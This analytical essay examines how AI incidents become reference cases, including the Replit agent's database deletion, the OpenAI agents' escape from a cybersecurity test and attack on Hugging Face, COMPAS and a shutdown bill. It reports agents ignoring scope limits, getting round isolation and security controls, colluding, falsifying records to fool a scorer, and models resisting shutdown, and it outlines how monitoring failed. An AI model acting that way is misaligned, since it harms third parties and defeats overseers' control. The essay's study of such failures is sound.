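Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, classifies the case under "Rogue Agents", one of ten risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The category covers agents that act as insider threats. Sotiropoulos writes that the agent deleted "Replit's production database", but the database was SaaStr's. Sotiropoulos also attributes the charge that the agent "hid it and lied about it" to Replit's chief executive, but the complaint came from Lemkin.

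*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses the Replit incident more precisely. It opens with Replit as an example of real damage and contrasts it with a demonstration that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, where nobody documented harm to a customer. The paper's catalogue has 487 records, 92 of which are failures that no attacker triggered. A widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents contains no such failures, because every test involves an attacker. Kumar and colleagues therefore see failures like Replit's as evidence of a gap in how security researchers test agents.

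#### Governance writers: what counts as evidence?

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) examines how an insurer could establish what had happened. It concludes that investigators should rely on logs, backups and the state of the database, because the agent's own account may be false. It also treats the code freeze as an instruction that no technical control enforced. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, analyst Andrew Cornwall recommended the governance that professional developers already know and warned against relying on AI guardrails alone.

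The advice about evidence also applies to the agent's apparent confession, the most quoted part of the story. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent "admitted" to panicking and ignoring instructions, and many accounts repeat this as an explanation. But the same agent had wrongly stated that the data was gone, so its account of its motives is hardly more reliable than its statement about the rollback. Lemkin drew a similar conclusion, telling Fortune that next time he would challenge what the agent said.

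#### What the retellings leave out

Several accounts omit the data recovery, even though Lemkin announced it on the first day. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated summary, refers to "permanent data loss". Sotiropoulos doesn't mention the recovery, and Kumar and colleagues refer to "real data loss" in their opening without saying it was temporary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has "Loss of Production Data" in its title but mentions delayed recovery in its description.

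Both reliability sources, Vanlightly and Kaya et al., report that the data was recovered. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense. Somebody writing about recovery can hardly leave that out, but an example of a dangerous agent works nearly as well, and is more alarming, if it ends with the deletion.

Retellings have also changed the role of the fake data. The press reported that the agent had invented about 4,000 users, and the OECD's summary presents fabricated data as an attempt to cover up the deletion. But according to TechTarget, Lemkin was already complaining on 17 July about fake data and fake reports that hid bugs, before he reported any deletion, so at least some of the fabrication was a separate, earlier problem. Headlines about an "entire company database" were also exaggerated, because the records belonged to one new app.

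### How far the cases travelled

The older cases show the three signs of a reference case unevenly:

| Case | Name needs no explanation | At least two professions | Outsiders acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes, among AI researchers | Yes: research, teaching, policy writing | In research: a standard test from 2017 |
| GPT-4o update | No | Yes: software, AI research | No clear example |
| Replit deletion | Not reliably | Yes: reliability, security, insurance | In research: a 2026 database study |

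The first two signs seem to conflict. Laidlaw could mention the boat without explaining it because the audience worked in the field that had made it famous. The Replit incident spread across more professions, but almost everybody who cites it retells it first. Even Vanlightly, writing ten days after the event and assuming his readers had seen Lemkin's post, summarised what had happened. The Hugging Face incident showed both signs, probably because weeks of news coverage had reached every profession at about the same time.

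Of the three, the Replit incident is closest to the Hugging Face incident in the range of people who can use it as a reference case. Several professions were already asking about backups, access rights and proof of loss, and a deleted database is relevant to all of these questions. The boat example matters mainly to people who design rewards. The lesson of the GPT-4o update is most useful to the few companies that release AI models to the public.

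There is little evidence that any of the three incidents led outsiders to act. The clearest changes were at OpenAI and Replit, which were fixing their own products. Laboratory tests are a modest kind of influence, and their link to the incidents is partly inferred. The gridworld's name and design leave little doubt about its origin, but Kaya and colleagues cite two other deletions alongside Replit. Other companies may have separated their databases after reading about Lemkin, but they would have had little reason to announce it.

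Newer deletions may already be replacing Replit's as the reference case. A chapter on isolating agents in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) opens with an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds that spring, and says the backups "could not be recovered". The description resembles one of the 2026 cases in Kaya and colleagues' study, an April deletion at PocketOS that also destroyed the backups stored with the database. The hosting provider there restored the data from its own backups. If the two accounts describe the same event, this retelling also leaves out the recovery, within a few months of the deletion.

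## What is lost when an incident is reduced to its name?

People who mention the Ford Pinto usually have in mind a story in which Ford's managers knew that the car's fuel tank could burst and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In that story, they sold the car anyway because they calculated that compensating the victims would cost less than fixing the tank. Mother Jones magazine told much the same story in its 1977 article "Pinto Madness".

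### The decision that nobody made

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, reject the central part of this story. They use original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was a routine outcome of work by separate units within the company.

This could plausibly happen at any large manufacturer. One group designs a car to a target weight and price, another runs crash tests, and another checks the legal requirements. Each can do its job reasonably well while nobody is responsible for putting the results together and asking whether the car is safe enough.

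Lee and Ermann also fault the usual story for ignoring the rest of the industry and its regulators. When the Pinto went on sale, no federal standard covered fuel leaks in rear-end collisions. The most damning document is a Ford memo that compared the cost of a safety change with a dollar value for the lives it would save. Ford's staff wrote it for a federal regulator, and it covered fuel leaks in rollovers for the whole industry's cars and light trucks, rather than the Pinto's tank.

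The simple version misdirects prevention because it blames the managers' characters. The obvious remedies are then to punish those managers and teach future ones better ethics. If Lee and Ermann are right, a company of decent people that divided the work the same way could produce the same car. Preventing that would require someone with access to all the test results and the authority to stop production, and probably a legal standard as well.

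A 1981 California appeals court ruling gives serious support to the other side. The court upheld punitive damages for a boy who was badly burned in a Pinto, and found evidence that Ford's management knew the crash-test results and put off a cheap repair. The two accounts are closer than they look, since managers can postpone a repair without anybody deciding to sell a deadly car. But explaining the delay as routine can excuse managers too much, because they are responsible for the routines.

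### The tanks and the weather

Unlike the Pinto story, which is about a real car, one of the best-known stories about neural networks (programs that learn from examples) may not be based on any real event.

In the story, the American army has researchers train a network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. They photograph woods with and without tanks, and the network learns to sort the pictures perfectly. Then somebody notices that the two sets of photographs were taken in different weather, and that the network has learned to tell sunshine from cloud. In Fraser's (1998) version, the researchers had locked some photographs in a vault to check that the network had not simply memorised the others, and it passed. This check could not reveal the problem, because photographs from the same two days would have the same difference in weather.

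In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen looked for the source of the tank story and concluded that it probably never happened. Readers who discussed the story in *Machine learning and unintended consequences* could trace it back only to a 1992 paper. That paper, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, already calls the story a "legend" and sets it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s and 1960s. *Detecting Tanks* also considers whether a report on a collection of military images was the original, but rules it out because of the 1992 paper. Fraser warned in 1998 that the story might be apocryphal.

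Every version of the tank story has the same moral, but the cause of the failure changes. Edward Fredkin and Marvin Minsky, both computer scientists, told their versions from memory. Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could pick out the picture with tanks. He stood up and suggested that it was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. If he remembered correctly, the network existed, but the famous failure began as his guess from the audience. Minsky blamed the way two rolls of film had been developed. In Branwen's summary, the network detected the time of day.

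Mateos (2017), writing to a mailing list, quotes Branwen's advice to stop repeating the story of an incident that may never have happened. Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real, but thinks the story exaggerates it and that people should use real examples. He would also rather they worried about larger risks, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Mateos thinks the story is still relevant, because a network always learns something from its data, and that may not be what its makers wanted.

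Mateos is right about the tank story's value as an explanation. It works as a thought experiment, and a student who hears it will understand why a test set needs to come from somewhere new. However, it is not evidence of how often such failures happen, how much harm they do or which precautions work. Nobody can settle a disagreement about the details, because there is no record to check. OpenAI's circling boat is a better example for warning about wrong goals, because it is backed by a published experiment.

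### Did the AI go rogue?

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had more than a thousand transcripts to work from, but people still argue over the two-word summary "rogue AI".

The phrase "went rogue" spread in the first days. *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* collects some of the early coverage, including The Hill's use of the phrase to describe agents and an Associated Press joke that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, had warned everybody.

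Part of the argument is about what "rogue" means. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard the agents only misbehaved, because although they broke into other people's systems, they were still running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them. Most newspapers used "rogue" more loosely, for agents that did something nobody wanted.

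#### The case that the models acted against their developers' intent

Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions told each agent to use only one intended weakness in its target, and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

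Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents cheat. This is hard to describe as following instructions. OpenAI accepts this, writing that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

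The record is less clear about what OpenAI's training had encouraged. One researcher pointed out to Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. OpenAI also trained for persistence. When the agents disobeyed their instructions, they may have been applying habits that OpenAI had rewarded elsewhere.

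#### The case that human choices were the cause

Eryk Salvaggio makes this argument most fully in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. He writes that OpenAI turned off all the model's safety mechanisms, gave it impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left a route to the internet through a server that supplied software. He calls the result "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" He also objects to the phrase "1,200 agents" because it suggests 1,200 independent minds when it means one model run 1,200 times.

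His point about the tasks is well supported. The others need correcting:

- OpenAI did not turn everything off. Wijk and colleagues report that it had disabled the filters that normally block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as they could tell, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one trained to comply with any request.
- The route to the internet was meant to be closed to the agents, and they had to defeat security controls to use it.
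- Salvaggio says that OpenAI did not even monitor the test, but a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in June. The failure was in what staff did next.
- About 95% of the agents in the attack came from one model and 5% from another, so "one model" is nearly right. But copies of one model can still divide up work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the group reached results that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a long-running agent could have reached alone.

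Salvaggio's remark about copies also supports his opponents' argument, because a thousand agents that share one model share its flaws. A tendency to join an attack will appear in nearly all of them at once.

Higgins goes further than Salvaggio. He writes that the agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do" and that later research had replaced the talk of cheating and hacking with an account of poorly restricted software following a logical path. The first claim is wrong, because OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another. The second presents a false choice, because software can follow a logical path and still be cheating, and in this case the path led into another company's servers. Higgins is more convincing when he complains about talk of AI "civilizations", which made the incident harder to understand. He cites an 11 September analysis in the Bulletin of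 the Atomic Scientists that also blamed human decisions and rejected the "rogue AI" explanation.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She adds that talk of autonomy suits OpenAI because it relieves it of responsibility and makes the models sound powerful. Better isolation would very likely have stopped this break-in, but "perfectly" is too strong, since agents were back online within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July.

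#### Why the wording matters to investigators

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued within days of the disclosure that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that an inquiry into the models' behaviour could end up giving OpenAI its defence. They want investigators to examine how the company designed the test environment and what its managers decided.

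The "rogue AI" story leaves out decisions that people at OpenAI certainly made, such as restarting the tests after the July outage. The popular Pinto story has the opposite flaw, since it attributes to a decision what may have been only routine.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far in rejecting the word "misaligned" along with "rogue". A regulator who refused to look at the models' behaviour would miss the possibility that training produced it, and training is also a management decision.

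#### The case for both

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* does not choose between the two explanations. It says that OpenAI lost control of its models, that the models hacked one of its partners and that the company took days to notice. Each of these facts describes either what the models did or what OpenAI failed to do, and the account needs both kinds. The article also dismisses a theory that the affair was a marketing stunt, pointing out that law enforcement was involved.

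This view fits the record best. The break-in would not have happened if the agents had stopped when they recognised that the attack was out of scope, or if the isolation had kept them from reaching Hugging Face, so neither failure can be called the real cause. OpenAI's technical report reflects this by grouping the planned fixes under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

Dubach separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed, which is a useful practice for anyone retelling the story. The word "rogue" merges the models' actions with what the system permitted.

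### What the outside investigators were not asked

Both sides of the dispute quote the report by Wijk and colleagues, which is the only long account by people from outside the two companies. Its scope was narrow. On 29 July METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
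4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a sensible question with an important answer, but it is also the one most likely to shift attention from the model to the test.

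The agreement left out three other questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the continuing compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

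Higgins says METR was "specifically disallowed" from investigating the restrictions on the agents. The report describes this limit as an agreement, which sounds milder but had the same result. His complaint about a narrow timetable is partly fair. OpenAI first planned for two days, then invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data each time. The researchers took no payment. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model.

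These limits affect every short version of the incident. Someone who says the AI went rogue makes a claim about the model's general tendencies, and the researchers did not study how those arose or how far they went. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the model would have tricked Hugging Face's staff, or resisted being turned off, if that had been the way to a better score. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to investigate this. Someone who says poor safeguards were to blame also relies mainly on OpenAI, because the researchers did not assess the safeguards. The independent evidence is strongest on what the agents did and wrote over about a week, which few people dispute.

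According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests retraining without parts of that data to see which parts caused the behaviour. Such experiments would test the claim that OpenAI's training taught the agents to act this way, which is currently supported only by OpenAI's own statement.

### The documentary

On 12 October Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, an episode of its quickly made documentary series Instadocs. According to *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), the film takes the agents' conversations from the report by Wijk and colleagues and gives the agents AI-generated voices. Showrunner Steve Yaccino said that the agents were "not a monolith" and that the voices should reflect their disagreements and emotional language.

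Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, appears in the film but dislikes it. In *Hugging Face CEO warns that Netflix's OpenAI hack documentary isn't accurate* (Bort, 2026), he complains that the makers "went for maximum anthropomorphism of the technology and full doomer mode". He said he had spent more than two hours with them trying to correct their mistakes. *Hugging Face CEO'su, Netflix'i yapay zeka belgeselinde felaket gibi göstermekle suçladı* (Haberler, 2026) reports that he also accused Netflix of leaving out details, and that Netflix had not responded as of 21 October.

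Delangue has an interest in a calmer story because his company depends on people being comfortable with AI. But Netflix's own summary supports some of his criticism. According to the summary, the intruders took about 17,000 actions on Hugging Face's systems over two days, but that count covers the whole campaign, part of which took place elsewhere. Netflix also writes that the agents "went to extraordinary lengths to cover their tracks". The agents did put great effort into falsifying their records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. A viewer would probably assume they were hiding from their makers.

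The human-sounding voice the film gives each agent is harder to judge. The agents did write excited messages, but Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI agents they used for their analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the behaviour was. The voices may add to that exaggeration. Bort, covering the dispute, mistakenly called the film "AI Gone Rogue".

### One sentence and the facts it drops

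A typical short version of the incident would be: "OpenAI's AI went rogue during a test and hacked Hugging Face." Every word is defensible if "rogue" has its looser meaning. The only preventive measure it suggests is a stronger cage for the AI. The sentence leaves out at least eight facts that suggest something more specific:

| Fact that the sentence drops | Measure that the fact suggests |
|---|---|
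| No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks | Check that tasks are solvable, and reward agents for reporting those that are not |
| Agents that should have worked alone could exchange messages | Test whether runs are sealed off from one another as well as from the internet |
| OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and some could run for days | Limit the number and length of runs, and have a person approve extensions |
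| Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued | Test whether a model stops at that point before using it on a large scale |
| OpenAI staff had seen warnings since May | Decide in advance which events staff must report, and to whom |
| Working Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the internet | Search for exposed credentials regularly and cancel them |
| The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday | Make sure that urgent alerts reach somebody at weekends |
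| Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack | Keep a tested model that responders can run themselves |

The claim that the weekend mattered is inferred from Hugging Face's later changes to its alerts, which suggest that weekend cover had been unreliable.

Other short versions leave out different facts. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* names two lapses, OpenAI's missing protections and Hugging Face's vulnerable database, so Hugging Face, the victim, also has something to fix. OODA Loop's *What Happened* includes a version that starts with models sharing ways to cheat during training, when they did not have "the excuse" of a hacking test. Someone who learned this version would look first at what OpenAI rewards in training and might hardly think about the sandbox.

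The name also omits the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Any remedy for that belief has drawbacks. OpenAI could tell agents truthfully that nobody checks. That might have spared Hugging Face, but the agents would probably have submitted the answers they got by cheating, leaving OpenAI with false test results and less reason to investigate them. If OpenAI did check, it would protect the results but give the agents a real reason to deceive the scorer.

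## What is lost when one case dominates thinking?

A security chief could know every detail of the Hugging Face incident and still have a poor idea of how AI usually goes wrong. The agents attacked from inside a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, an unusual setting for an AI system. Most people harmed by AI encounter it elsewhere, such as in a scam call or a police database. If one case takes up most of the attention, these other harms can go unstudied, even when everybody describes the famous case correctly.

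### The same few objects

In *Model Cases* (2021), the sociologist Monika Krause describes how a few cases come to dominate thinking in academic fields. Biologists repeatedly study a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, to understand heredity or disease. Krause argues that scholars in the social sciences and humanities do much the same, usually with less awareness of it. They have taken much of their idea of revolution from the French Revolution, and much of their idea of a profession from doctors.

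Krause separates the material research object, which a researcher examines, from the epistemic research object, which the researcher wants to understand. A sociologist might examine doctors to understand professions. This works well as long as everybody remembers the difference. If they forget, they mistake peculiarities of medicine for features of professions in general, and other occupations start to look like professions that failed to develop properly.

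Studying one object repeatedly lets researchers check and extend one another's work, and lets newcomers learn from examples that everyone knows. It also reduces coverage of other objects, more than it needs to, because scholars often choose what to study for reasons unrelated to how typical it is. Krause lists convenience, popular ideas about what a good example looks like, and the habits of a discipline among these reasons. She wants fields to keep their model cases but treat each one as a particular object with its own oddities, and to study neglected objects on purpose.

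People who cite the Hugging Face incident have had only a few months to document its oddities, whereas biologists have spent a century documenting those of the fruit fly. They also did not choose the incident for being typical.

### What researchers learned from COMPAS, and what they missed

The best-documented model case in AI is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica made it famous in May 2016 with the article *Machine Bias*. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk.

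Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for black and white defendants, because roughly the same share of each group with that rating went on to reoffend. Both sides had described the data correctly but were using different definitions of fairness, and researchers soon proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed this with a short formula. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway:

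FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose a court scores two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first group and 400 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the score flags 65% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 325 people and wrongly flags about 217, or 43% of those who will not reoffend. In the second, it correctly flags 260 and wrongly flags about 173, or 29%. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

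This is the kind of depth Krause has in mind. A dispute over one county's records led to a result that holds for any risk score in any court, because it depends only on arithmetic.

ProPublica also published its data, and the problems came from how researchers used it. The file was free and easy to use, and it recorded race. Researchers tested new methods for making algorithms fairer on the COMPAS data, and later researchers used the same file to compare their results with earlier ones. It became a standard test in fairness research, even for people with no particular interest in courts.

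In *It's COMPASlicated*, Michelle Bao and colleagues (2021) argue that this dataset and similar ones are poor tests, and show that they contain measurement biases, including in the outcome researchers try to predict. The dataset records new charges, which depend on what the police do as well as on what defendants do. If police arrest black residents more often for the same behaviour, a model could predict the recorded outcome perfectly, and so look successful to a researcher who checks only the test result, while still treating those residents unfairly.

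The file also contains a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This kept too many reoffenders in the data and raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The error hardly affected the false positive rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main finding. But it matters to anyone who uses the file to predict how often people reoffend, a purpose ProPublica did not design it for.

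Bao and colleagues object more broadly that the test ignores how courts use the scores. A judge receives a score as advice and may ignore it, or follow it more readily for some defendants than for others, so a fairer score does not guarantee fairer decisions. Researchers who repeat an old experiment also inherit its assumptions about which mistakes matter most, often without defending them. Bao and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a good benchmark for something as complex as criminal justice.

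Some things have improved since. *Retiring Adult* (Frances Ding and colleagues, 2021) replaced another overused dataset, drawn from the 1994 American census, with newer data covering many more places and years. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Alessandro Fabris and colleagues, 2022) documented more than two hundred alternatives to help researchers choose a suitable one, but also found that COMPAS was still among the three most popular. A known flaw is apparently not enough to displace a model case when everyone benefits from using the same one. Researchers have kept using COMPAS partly because a paper that drops the usual test is harder to compare with earlier ones.

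### A shutdown law and a detection problem

Legislators also use famous cases, and the AI Kill Switch Act is a good test of whether doing so can lead them to focus on the wrong problem. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

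The bill's text does not mention Hugging Face. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented the proposal as following the attack, which is true of the bill's announcement but not of its draft. The sponsors had the remedy before the example, as American legislators did with money laundering and Bank of Boston.

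In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), an announcement from Ted Lieu's office, the bill's sponsors say that no law requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. They cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. They also want reports and preserved records so that people learn from failures. As recent examples, they name the Hugging Face incident and the government's restriction of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They say the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to restrict the models.

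Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* (2026) reports that, in the second episode, the government told Anthropic on 12 June to block foreign nationals from the two models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode supports the sponsors' wish for a clearer legal process, but it doesn't show that a company was unable to turn a model off.

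#### Eleven days before the alert

The Hugging Face incident does not show that either. By OpenAI's account, the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, the alert came 11 days later, on 19 July, and staff soon stopped the runs. OpenAI could have stopped the agents throughout that time, but nobody able to do so knew it was necessary. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, so even an instant shutdown on 19 July would have been too late to stop it.

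The June alert is even harder to connect to a shutdown law, because the on-call staff saw no reason to press the switch, and a better switch would not have changed that.

The bill would not require companies to detect incidents. Its deadline for reporting a covered incident is 15 days after the company "becomes aware" of it. If the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, the report would have been due on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The government's emergency power also depends on somebody knowing that an incident has happened and whose system caused it.

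Fox News concludes that the bill's emergency power would probably not have covered the incident, because the definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue the opposite, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company would presumably rely on that phrase. The June episode doesn't fit the definition well either, because the government was worried about what the models could do, and the definition requires that something has already happened.

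#### What a shutdown duty would have improved

The bill would still have addressed a weakness. Shutting down a model that exists in many copies is harder than shutting down one test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version still running. A company legally required to shut down a model would need an accurate list of where it was running, which OpenAI evidently did not have.

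The bill also asks the department to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down when there is evidence of a credible risk. Such rules might have given the on-call staff in June an option short of cancelling the run. But they would still have had to recognize the activity as a risk before using that option, so the response would still have depended on detection.

Other evidence in the announcement is more relevant to the bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, refers to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being shut down. If a deployed model did that, a tested means of shutdown would be very important. These experiments are much less famous than the Hugging Face incident, which is probably why the sponsors led with the incident.

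A bill that relies on the wrong example can still be good, but the risk is that Congress passes a shutdown duty, considers the Hugging Face problem solved, and leaves monitoring to the companies. Congress had other proposals, including the AI Incident Reporting Act, which dates from 25 June, before the incident. A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, published by Ted Lieu's office. An auditor might test whether alerts reach someone with the authority to act, which is much closer to what failed at OpenAI.

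### Eleven months without a filter

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a very different near miss in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers.

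The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, often inadequately. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's usual reviews could not find the flagged conversations.

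Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors and its own staff had written on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to obtain harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also thinks similar gaps are now more likely to exist.

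The Next Web calls this the most serious matter in the report and says most coverage led with something else. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on the general rise in risk and an unreleased model. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) cites "recent internal cyber incidents" and gives misalignment and cybersecurity, both already familiar from July, as the reasons for concern.

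The July incidents also influenced Anthropic's own ratings. Citing recent disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". That seems a sensible response to a surprise, but a company that has just had one kind of surprise may then look mainly for others like it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), worries that Anthropic's choice of three main threats will lead people to neglect others. Cybersecurity is not among the three, which he finds odd, so a famous case does not automatically change a formal risk assessment.

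The Hugging Face incident does not fully explain why the lapse in the filters drew so little interest. The lapse had no known victim and no vivid transcript, and Anthropic disclosed it in a very long document. The press might have ignored it even in a quiet summer. There is also some reason to give more attention to a break-in that happened than to misuse that apparently did not. But the lapse lasted far longer than the break-in, involved a more dangerous subject, and became public only through Anthropic's own account.

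The difference in how other companies responded may matter more. The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic says it published the lapse in its filters partly so that other developers would look for the same gap, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable. That article appeared within days of the report, which is too soon to judge, and a company could have checked privately. Even so, the filter lapse is harder to raise in a meeting because it has no name that lets a manager simply ask, "Could we have a Hugging Face?"

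Some incidents cannot become shared cases because their details are withheld. When Anthropic asked Claude to review the draft report, Claude criticised the company for completely redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Outsiders cannot tell whether Claude was right, or whether the incident deserved more study than the famous one.

### Harms that arrive one at a time

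Fraud and wrongful arrest are too common to make good news stories. The Hugging Face incident is number 1,604 in the AI Incident Database and had 12 linked reports in mid-August. Many of the events before it involved one victim and drew little coverage. We can't tell from such figures how often each kind of harm happens.

Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, in about 860,000 complaints. The totals do not separate out scams that used AI, and victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The best-known case of AI fraud is that of the engineering firm Arup, which lost about $25 million in early 2024 after an employee joined a video call with faked versions of colleagues. That case is useful for training finance staff, but a retired person who loses a few thousand dollars to a cloned voice needs different protection, perhaps from a bank or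 a telephone company.

Companies that make AI models see some of this misuse directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and explains them through case studies. A fraud team can learn from case studies how a new scam works, but it would also need to know how many people the scam reaches to decide how many investigators to assign.

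Wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition are much rarer, or at least harder to count. The Washington Post had found eight in the United States by January 2025. That is a minimum, because police often do not tell defendants that software identified them. The best-known victim is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone and to audit its earlier cases back to 2017. A reference case can therefore also help people with a less spectacular problem, if someone does the work of building one.

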